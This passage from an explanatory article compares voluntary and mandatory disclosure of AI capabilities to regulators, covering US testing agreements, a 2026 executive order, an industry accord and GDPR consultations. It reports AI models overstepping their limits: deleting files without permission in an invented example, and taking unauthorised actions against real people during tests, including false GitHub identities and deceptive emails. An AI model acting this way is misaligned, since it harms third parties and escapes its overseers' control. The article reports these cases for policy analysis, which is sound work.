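# Voluntary disclosure of AI capabilities and limits to regulators, compared with mandatory rules

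## What does it mean to disclose an AI system's capabilities and limits to a regulator?

Companies that build AI systems know things about them that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how a system scored in tests of dangerous skills, where it tends to fail, and what went wrong when the company's own staff began using it. Disclosure to a regulator means giving such information to a public authority, often before releasing the system to customers or the public. Some companies do this voluntarily, meaning that no law requires it and they face no legal penalty for refusing. Disclosure is mandatory when a law requires it and penalises omission or falsehood. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

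Voluntary disclosure took its present shape in July 2023, when seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Two concern disclosure. The companies agreed to work toward "information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. They also agreed to report publicly on each major new model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

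The founding document of voluntary disclosure to authorities is much more specific about what companies will tell the public than about what they will tell governments. Public reports should cover the safety evaluations the company ran, significant limitations in performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). For governments, the companies promise to set up or join a forum and to engage "as appropriate", without specifying what any government will receive or when.

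In the first round of voluntary commitments to the White House, those about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they allowed a company that trailed the leaders to launch a new flagship model without reporting on it. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* set the threshold at each company's own previous best model instead. In both rounds, the companies meant the promises to last only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The companies have kept their promises unevenly, and some of that regulation has since arrived.

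### What a disclosure contains

A capability assessment is a documented test of what a system can do, including anything dangerous, and of the conditions under which it can do it. Stated limits are the developer's account of where the system fails, what customers should not use it for and what nobody tested. Monitoring results are findings, such as errors, misuse and incidents, from watching the system in trial, internal or public use. The file below and its model, Larch 2, are invented.

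| Kind of content | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| Capability assessment | In March, six staff and two outside virologists tested whether Larch 2 can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. It found 41 of 60. Trained biologists with a search engine found 33. The testers used a version without refusal training, with web access and five attempts per protocol. |
| Stated limits | Larch 2 miscalculates children's drug doses in about one case in 30, and more often outside English. Customers should not use it to prescribe. We did not test it on tasks longer than eight hours. |
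| Monitoring results | Over five weeks, 900 employees used Larch 2 for coding. In 14 sessions it deleted files it had no permission to touch. We then restricted its access. Two more cases followed. |

The test conditions matter as much as the score. With its refusal training in place, Larch 2 might have declined most of the 60 protocols. An authority could have learned from the resulting low score how the product on sale behaved, but little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy. For this reason, developers often give government testers a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Even this kind of test shows only the minimum a model can do, since testers may have missed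 a better way to prompt it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledged that evaluations "may not be able to fully understand the limits of capabilities".

Companies supply some of this content more readily than the rest. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined fact sheets that AI vendors fill in voluntarily for public agencies. The sheets often described intended uses and limitations well but included far less about how the vendor had evaluated the system. If the Larch 2 file followed this pattern, an agency would get the middle row and little of the row above it.

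Companies put new models to work in-house first, so monitoring results can exist before any launch. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones, such as the ability to change the company's code or start training runs. A "pre-deployment" model can therefore already be doing consequential work. Internal use doesn't generate the complaints, press coverage and outside research that a public product does, so an authority learns of the 14 sessions with deleted files only if the company reports them.

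Some proposals would have companies report earlier, and report more than these three kinds of content. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that companies tell governments, before training starts, how much computing power they expect to use and what capability level they expect to reach. Computing power and dataset size roughly predict capability, so an authority could compare the two forecasts and ask the company about any mismatch.

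### Who receives it, and what they can do

The same file has different consequences depending on where the company sends it.

| Recipient | Can it compel answers? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| AI testing institute (UK AI Security Institute, CAISI) | Usually not; it works by agreement | No; it advises |
| AI regulator (European Commission, through its AI Office) | Yes, including access to the model | It gives no prior approval, but can act against a model on the market |
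| Data-protection authority (Irish Data Protection Commission) | Yes, on the use of personal data | Yes, if the release depends on data use that it bans |
| Sector regulator (US Food and Drug Administration) | Yes, within its sector | Often; many products need its permission first |
| Public audit office (US Government Accountability Office) | From the public bodies it audits, seldom from developers | No; it reports to the legislature |
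| Private auditor | Only as far as a contract or statute provides | No; it can withhold a favourable opinion |

The testing institutes probably see the most of frontier models before release, though they have the least formal power over them. The UK government wrote in its institute's founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. The institute does have expertise. Now called the AI Security Institute, it employs more than 100 technical staff, and government testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that no company holds.

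The European Commission, by contrast, has legal powers to obtain information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it can request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, set a deadline and threaten fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, Article 92 lets it demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to run tests. Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The same article contains a useful hybrid of voluntary and mandatory rules, in which a provider can offer to reduce a risk and the Commission can then make the offer legally binding.

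A data-protection authority enforces the law on personal data. In the EU, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets the authority demand information from a company and ban a particular use of data. These powers are strong but narrow in scope. The authority can ask whose messages went into the training data and on what legal ground, but its remit doesn't cover whether the model helps people make pathogens.

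Sector regulators come closest to supervising development as it happens. Kwon and Casper cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors inside nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data, and the requirement that drug companies submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. But these powers apply only to products within a sector, so software that reads X-rays can count as a medical device even though the general-purpose model it is built on belongs to no sector.

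When a government agency buys or uses AI, a public audit office can demand the agency's records, which may include what the vendor told the agency. A private auditor can carry out an independent audit, in which a party outside the company checks the developer's claims against the evidence behind them. The auditor's access to that evidence depends on its contract or on any law that requires the audit.

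*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says a government recipient needs the security to protect the information, the technical competence to understand it, the legal authority and resources to act on it, and independence. Few of the bodies in the table have all of these for frontier models. The testing institutes lack the authority to act, and data-protection authorities were not set up to assess a virology test.

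### What the authority learns and the public does not

Disclosing information to a regulator is different from publishing it, even though regulators can read what companies publish. Rivals and attackers can also read a published report, so companies leave things out. A regulator can receive the omitted information in confidence and ask follow-up questions.

Companies built this split into the second big pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a database copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets out how it will test its models and which safeguards each level of danger requires. Each also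 promised to tell the public how it applies the framework, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. Companies should still share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

In this text, a company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. An American developer that informs only the US government has therefore arguably kept its commitment, even if most of its users live elsewhere. The phrase "as appropriate" also leaves the company to decide what to disclose and when.

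Some information should stay confidential because publishing it would be dangerous, such as a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen or a full description of a company's defences against theft. Belfield suggests that a company could state publicly whether its security meets its commitments and tell only trusted actors which measures it has taken. Confidentiality also protects trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, would send details of training methods only to governments, but would also share test results and incidents with independent experts and with other developers that report in return. They admit that these categories are hard to separate, since a technique for making a model safer can also be part of what makes it capable.

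EU law sorts information in a similar way. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a system that gives sensitive information to narrower audiences in confidence and gives the public a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's *Recital 167*, authorities must also protect their own investigations, a reason for confidentiality unrelated to the company's interests.

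Confidentiality can also spare a company embarrassment or a lawsuit. Developers often call their training data commercially sensitive, and Belfield notes the allegation that openness would reveal copyrighted material and give evidence to the people suing them. An outsider cannot tell which motive a developer has. The public may also wait a long time for a general picture. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduced the institute's first public overview of trends, which drew on two years of testing.

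### Five steps from choice to duty

Several arrangements fall between voluntary disclosure and disclosure enforced by fines. It helps to sort them into five steps, based on what makes the company keep its commitments.

1. Unilateral disclosure. The company decides what to release, usually in a model card (a short document on a model's uses, performance and limits) or a system card, which covers the whole product around the model. Nothing stops it from releasing less next time. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, records that Meta broke down the training data of its LLaMA model by source, then described LLaMA 2's only as a "new mix" of publicly available data. Because every company chooses its own format, the agency found, readers struggle to tell something hidden from something unknown.

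2. A public pledge. The commitments of 2023 and 2024 belong here. Outsiders can hold the company to a text, but the sanction is embarrassment.

3. A signed access agreement. The company agrees with a particular body on testing and information-sharing. In May 2026 CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, NIST reported, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased. A company still chooses whether to sign.

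4. A code that eases proof of legal compliance. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing is optional, but the law behind it is not. Article 55 of the AI Act lets providers of the riskiest models rely on such a code to show that they meet their obligations. A company that declines to sign has to show it some other way.

5. A statutory duty with penalties. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation for every general-purpose model and, for the most advanced, notification of the Commission, risk assessment and incident reporting. California and New York have passed disclosure laws of their own.

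More demanding disclosure does not guarantee better information. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to report test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously, because a company cannot report a danger it never looked for. They propose legal protection for companies that report in good faith and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

An arrangement's official label also doesn't determine which step it belongs to. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Judging that claim requires knowing what happens to a company that refuses, but Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the government had still not released the text.

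## How does voluntary pre-release access for governments work, and how voluntary is it?

Governments test unreleased AI models mostly through voluntary agreements signed by developers and testing institutes. The developer gives the institute access to a model before launch, hears the findings and then decides for itself whether to release the model. Britain uses this system, as did the United States until June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and, two weeks later, asked OpenAI to hold back a public launch. American developers still sign up by choice, but they now know that the government can intervene if a model worries it.

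### From agreement to release

The first American agreements date from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed one with the body that later became CAISI. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says the government was to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". It also notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and covered only some frontier developers. The three agreements of May 2026 improved coverage.

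Supporters like that this arrangement requires little. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, endorses a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for developers to give CAISI access to any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. The government could then prepare for threats through existing channels, without new legislation.

The UK institute also depends on companies' goodwill. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, which are statements of intent without legal force. The OpenAI memorandum provides for closer sharing of technical information with the institute, but neither company gave up its right to decide when to launch.

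Anthropic, for example, signed its American agreement in August 2024 and gave both governments' institutes the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that October. The institutes tested the model's skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and compared the results with those of earlier models. They also tried to get past its safeguards. In most attempts, publicly known techniques got the model to answer requests it should have refused, which the institutes described as consistent with research on other AI systems.

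Anthropic released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do. The institutes published their joint report four weeks after the launch and warned readers not to treat it as a judgement on whether the model was safe or fit for release. The tests had no pass mark, and under the August agreement the American institute's role after testing was to give the company feedback on possible safety improvements.

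### What testing has changed

Feedback of this kind has led to repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that British testers had been probing its safeguards against biological misuse since May, two months before it launched ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering and to others by retraining its filters or enforcing its policies differently. CAISI also had early access to the product, but only after launch did it find two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but only the British work led to repairs before release.

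Anthropic published a similar account that month. It had given both institutes prototypes of its safeguards before putting them into use, along with several later versions. One attack the testers found exposed a general weakness, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching only that fault. Both accounts come from the developers, who chose which findings to publish. Still, the accounts describe specific faults that the companies' own staff had missed, which a company has little reason to invent.

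Testing powerful models has also become risky. In July 2026 the UK institute ran hacking evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access on and important safety filters off, to see what the models could do. They took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The actions included creating false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. According to the institute, they stemmed from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. Its researchers did not fully understand why the models had strayed from the test environment, and it began building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

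The results also matter less if the testers are not independent. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News in November, reported that the White House had drawn the American center's staff into reporting informally to one of its offices. The story calls the center CAISSI, apparently a new name for CAISI that adds "super intelligence". The center belongs to the Commerce Department, and developers signed agreements with it on the understanding that technical staff would handle their models. If political staff see results early, a developer has to consider who else in government might use them and for what.

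### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 covers access before release. According to the Center for American Progress, the order originated with Anthropic's announcement in April that a new model called Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities.

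The section gives several departments 60 days to build two things, one of which is a classified benchmark (a secret set of tests) for "advanced cyber capabilities". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The Director must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director. Officials may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order gives developers no right to see the tests or the threshold.

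The benchmark covers only hacking, so the invented model Larch 2's score on laboratory protocols would not make it a covered model, even if biologists found the score worrying. Its tendency to delete files would not count either, unless the benchmark included something similar. CAISI's agreements are not limited to hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift away from AI safety, in the sense of giving systems human values, and toward protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

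The departments must also design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and power companies.

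Under the order, the government could have a model up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Many news reports wrongly described this as a 30-day review before public release. If Larch 2 did qualify and its maker planned to give it to a group of banks on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January. The order sets no date for release to everyone else. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis, points out that the order also does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' exclusive access may last. A model could in principle stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely. According to press reports cited in the analysis, an earlier plan gave the government 90 days, and the cut to 30 did much to soften industry opposition.

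The government's access comes with conditions meant to protect the developer, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, insider leaks and what officials may do with the model. The order leaves the details to the framework. These conditions matter because, as the Congressional Research Service warns, a store of sensitive model details in federal systems would attract attackers. The service also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built their models, what data they used and what their own adversarial tests found.

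The administration's case rests on a clause under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Just Security's analysis gives the administration little credit for this, since the order invokes no statute and a court would quickly have blocked a licensing system without one. The clause also applies only to powers created by that section of the order, and a later section leaves intact every power that agencies already hold under other laws. Those powers include export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

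### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration met its own deadline. An official said in early August that the framework was complete, according to Stanciuc (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* describes the government as inviting the laboratories to take part rather than compelling them. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the arrangement.

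The government did not publish it. Outsiders know about it from people who attended the briefing or spoke to those who did. According to the accounts Nolan collected, a covered model is closed-source (its developer doesn't let others download it), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risk". Companies should submit models that are as close to launch as possible. A mix of administration officials will review them, so no single agency is responsible.

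Late submission helps a government learn how the finished product behaves. It is less useful for discovering what a model did during development, when the company's own staff may already have been using it for months. One reported term would restrict internal use, which governments have mostly ignored. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's employees would face limits on using it. But these restrictions would begin only when the company submits the model.

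The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American companies that publish such models cannot tell whether this helps or harms them. They avoid a review, but customers may prefer products that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also means the framework will not give the government access to the Chinese open-weight models that worry it most, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI probably would not volunteer them anyway.

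There is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a published hacking test would show attackers which skills the government fears, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. It is harder to see why the list of trusted partners, the grounds for designating a model or the length of a review should also be secret. Conner also says it is unknown whether the framework stops an American developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. If it does, it could reduce the UK institute's access, which depends on the same companies.

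### The accord of 29 September 2026

A third arrangement followed within two months, on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement after a meeting at the White House. President Trump published the agreement, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, is not a signatory.

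The signatories made four commitments:

1. To set up internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends. The controls should prevent models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they have no business in.
2. To give an internal team the job of monitoring these risks and enough power to deal with them.
3. To bring in outside auditors or evaluators, who assess whether the controls work.
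4. To have an independent committee of the board oversee the findings and the company's response.

The first commitment reflects a summer of security breaches by AI models. AI agents at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breaches by their own models during safety tests. These breaches happened before release, inside the companies or their contractors, so a 30-day review of a finished model would have come too late.

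The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment to board review is weaker. The companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to White House wording in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. There is no deadline for auditors to finish their work, so a committee that meets in January will probably have little to review from an auditor hired in late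 December.

None of these commitments requires anyone to report the auditors' findings to the government. The findings go to the company's internal team, which deals with the risks, and to the board committee that oversees that team. The White House statement on the December deadlines doesn't add a reporting requirement either. Officials can ask what an auditor found, and a company can choose to tell them, but otherwise the findings stay inside the company.

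Even a company's own board may have trouble judging the audit report it receives. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define a qualified auditor and has no test of independence or rule on conflicts of interest. A developer that hired the consultants who designed its controls, agreed on a narrow scope and received a favourable report would keep the commitment, as would one that hired a demanding firm and gave it wide access. Although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and stands to gain from stricter entry rules, the omission is plain.

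The administration has openly defended the lack of compulsion. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to inspect. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called a path toward self-regulation largely positive but said other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

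The three American arrangements now operate side by side:

| Arrangement | What the company provides | Who receives it | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (2024 and 2026) | Major new models, before and after release | CAISI | Announcements and some test reports |
| Framework under Order 14409 (August 2026) | Covered models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Officials from several agencies | The order, but not the framework |
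| Accord (September 2026) | Evidence about its internal controls | An auditor it hires and a committee of its board | The commitments and deadlines |

None of the published texts contains a penalty for declining. American disclosure would be as voluntary as British disclosure if these texts were all that mattered.

### Two models withdrawn, one held back

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter ordering it to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Fable 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all users worldwide. It presumably had little choice, because an online service cannot easily tell citizens from foreign nationals. The models returned on 1 July.

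Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. The department's export rules let it tell an individual company, privately and in writing, that a certain kind of export now needs a licence. The rules also cover "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague from abroad, that can legally count as exporting it to the colleague's home country. The department applied both rules to the use of a chatbot.

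The difficulty is that a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's source code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the rules expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them.

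The letter had other weaknesses. One of the rules it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China and Russia, but the ban covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. Adding model weights to the standing list of controlled items might have been a firmer route. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have done this, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the ban. A week later, Anthropic was getting its models back.

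OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. On 26 June, it announced that, at the government's request, it would begin with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had told the government about their participation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a geopolitical intelligence firm, went further and described the partners as vetted by the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

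No published rule required OpenAI to wait for that signal, and the framework didn't yet exist. The company had chosen to disclose a model's capabilities to the government, which used the information to ask for a delay. If the government's concern was sound, this is roughly what supporters of voluntary disclosure hope for. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was, because neither side explained what the government had found or what changed in the twelve days before the go-ahead.

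### The case that this is licensing

Critics across the political spectrum describe the arrangement as licensing or involuntary pre-approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who can have it early and when the public can. It grants that no single step created a licensing regime, but thinks the steps together amount to one. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) says events have confirmed its author's view, stated when Trump signed the order, that it was a system of involuntary pre-approval. In August, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute likewise described a "de facto licensing regime" built behind closed doors.

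The June letter imposed an export licence requirement on two named Anthropic models. This requirement came under a different law from the executive order, but a company that needs a licence to serve foreigners and cannot separate them from its other customers effectively needs a licence to operate.

These critics are most troubled that the system lacks the protections of ordinary licensing. A drug company seeking approval can read the standard it must meet and challenge a refusal in court, whereas an AI developer faces a secret threshold and an unpublished framework. Under a standard clause, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not use it to contest a designation. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could approve one company's model and hold back its rival's, or let only one political party have an advanced model before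 an election. These abuses are hypothetical, but the center supports its warning with the administration's record of retaliation against opponents, including its long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

The administration describes the same events as cooperation. It says it works "hand-in-hand with American industry", has disclaimed any licensing requirement in writing, and asks companies for help without ordering them to give it. This account has some merit. The two restrictions that critics cite date from June 2026, before the framework was ready, and both ended within three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly. Officials who believed that a widely available model could help foreign hackers had no law designed for that situation.

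Giving a model to American testers still counts as voluntary disclosure. No company has publicly turned down the framework and suffered for it, and the June events are weaker evidence than critics suggest of what happens to a company that refuses. The letter was about foreigners' access, and nobody has shown that Anthropic lost its models because it declined a test or withheld information.

The timing of a release is less clearly voluntary. Two weeks after the government took a competitor's models off the market with a single letter, OpenAI received a request to limit its own launch and complied. Even without a threat, a request from a government that has just used such a power is hard to regard as an ordinary one. By 16 June, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had suggested that the Fable 5 ban might be a preview of how regulation under the order would really work (Brennan Center,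 2026).

The episode may also affect what companies disclose. Anthropic publicly described Mythos's hacking ability in April, and by June it had lost the use of that model's successor. OpenAI briefed the government, and its launch was delayed. Other developers might conclude that being candid leads to restrictions or delays. They might equally conclude that the government will find out anyway, and that it is better to be on good terms when it does. Because the framework is secret, it is difficult for outsiders to tell which conclusion companies have drawn.

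Just Security's analysis attributes companies' participation less to fear and more to commercial interest. The leading developers have billions of dollars at stake and would like protection from competitors. A framework they helped to design gives them official standing as responsible firms, early influence over the rules and a say in who counts as a trusted partner. On this view, the arrangement is voluntary for the companies that helped to design it but puts pressure on everyone else. Nolan found smaller laboratories and open-source developers worried about this. Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to approach the relevant agencies and position themselves for trusted-partner status, although the order contained no criteria for getting it.

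## What do developers tell data-protection authorities before launch, and what follows?

Although data-protection authorities have legal powers, AI developers' briefings to them before a launch are mostly voluntary, because the law leaves each company to judge whether its plans are risky enough to require a consultation.

### A duty that depends on the company's own verdict

Two articles of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), set the rules. Article 35 requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The company must describe what it will do with the data, why it needs to, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how it will prevent that. It doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to anybody. Britain kept these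 rules when it left the EU.

Article 36 also requires companies to consult the authority before starting, but only for some projects. It refers to high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it, which could cover nearly every project that needs a DPIA. Regulators read it more narrowly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Prior Consultation*, tells companies to consult it when their safeguards cannot deal with the remaining high risks.

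Suppose the maker of the hypothetical model Larch 2 wants to train its successor on customers' chats. In its DPIA, the company identifies a risk that the new model will repeat one person's medical history to another. It adds a filter that removes names and health details, and concludes that the remaining risk is moderate. It has now met its duties under both articles without telling the authority anything.

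If the company had concluded that the filter missed too much, it would have had to send the authority the DPIA, the project's purposes and methods, the safeguards, the division of responsibilities and anything else the authority requested. If the authority received the file on 1 March and thought the plan would break the law, it would have until 26 April to give written advice. It could extend this by six weeks, to 7 June, for a complex case, and could pause the deadline while it waited for information. It could also use its ordinary powers, including a ban.

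A company in a hurry therefore has good reason to decide that its safeguards are sufficient. There seem to be no Europe-wide figures on how often companies use prior consultation. The Irish commission's statements on Meta and X, discussed below, describe "engagement" with the companies and do not mention Article 36.

The fines encourage companies to talk to the authority anyway. Skipping a DPIA or a required consultation can cost up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Using personal data without a valid legal ground, or disobeying the authority's orders, can cost up to €20 million or 4%, which is €4 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. A developer unsure whether it may train on people's posts would rather hear the regulator's objections before spending money on training.

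An informal briefing is voluntary disclosure because a developer can refuse it without penalty, but the authority can respond with a formal order for the same information. Most of the large American developers deal mainly with the Irish authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and for Google, Meta and X that country is Ireland.

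### Google's Bard

In June 2023 Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it intended to launch its chatbot, Bard, in the EU that week. Deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said the commission had not had "any detailed briefing nor sight of a data protection impact assessment", Silicon Republic reported. Google then postponed the launch, according to *Google delays Bard AI tool rollout in EU after intervention* (Clark, 2023).

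Google launched Bard in the EU a month later, on 13 July. By then it had told users more about how it handled their data and let them opt out of some uses. Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) quotes a spokesperson for the Irish commission, who credited the company with "increased transparency and changes to controls for users".

The commission got these changes without issuing an order, but they affected notices and settings. Google had already trained PaLM 2, the model behind Bard. In September 2024 the commission opened a formal inquiry into PaLM 2. GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models* links the inquiry to the duty to carry out a DPIA. The 2023 talks had evidently not settled whether Google met its obligations when it built the model.

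A letter to Google from the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an unusually detailed picture of what a data-protection authority wants to know. Bard was already available in Britain when ICO (2023) wrote on 15 June. Its requests, some of them redacted in the published copy, included:

- any DPIAs on Bard or PaLM 2, and the reasoning behind any claim that Google's "legitimate interests" allowed it to use personal data without consent
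- the sources of personal data in the training set, including other Google services and outside suppliers
- the filters that remove personal data from Bard's answers, and the steps Google took to correct or erase inaccurate training data
- the number of complaints and data requests from people in the UK since January, and what they were about
- any assessment of how likely children were to use the service

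The complaints are a form of monitoring result, and an account of what the filters miss would count as disclosing a limit. The ICO did not ask for a capability assessment of the kind that testing institutes carry out. It gave Google three weeks to reply and said it could follow up with an information notice, a formal demand backed by legal penalties.

### Meta's training on public posts

Meta went to the Irish commission earlier, before it had trained on the data. In March 2024 it told the commission that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram across the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EEA). The commission reviewed Meta's first letters, found several problems and raised them with the company. Meta had meant to give users until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's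 AI training model*, but by mid-June it had agreed to pause.

Meta called the regulator's request a step backwards for European innovation (Paganini, 2025, *Meta plans to train AI on EU user data from May 27*). The commission was unsure how the law applied to AI training, so in September it asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for a formal opinion.

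The board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. It accepted that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interests as their legal ground, if people's rights do not outweigh those interests. It also warned that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous. Authorities still have to apply these general criteria case by case.

Meta then revised its plan and sent the commission new documents, including an updated DPIA. The commission consulted other European authorities and made recommendations. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta made these changes before its planned restart on 27 May 2025:

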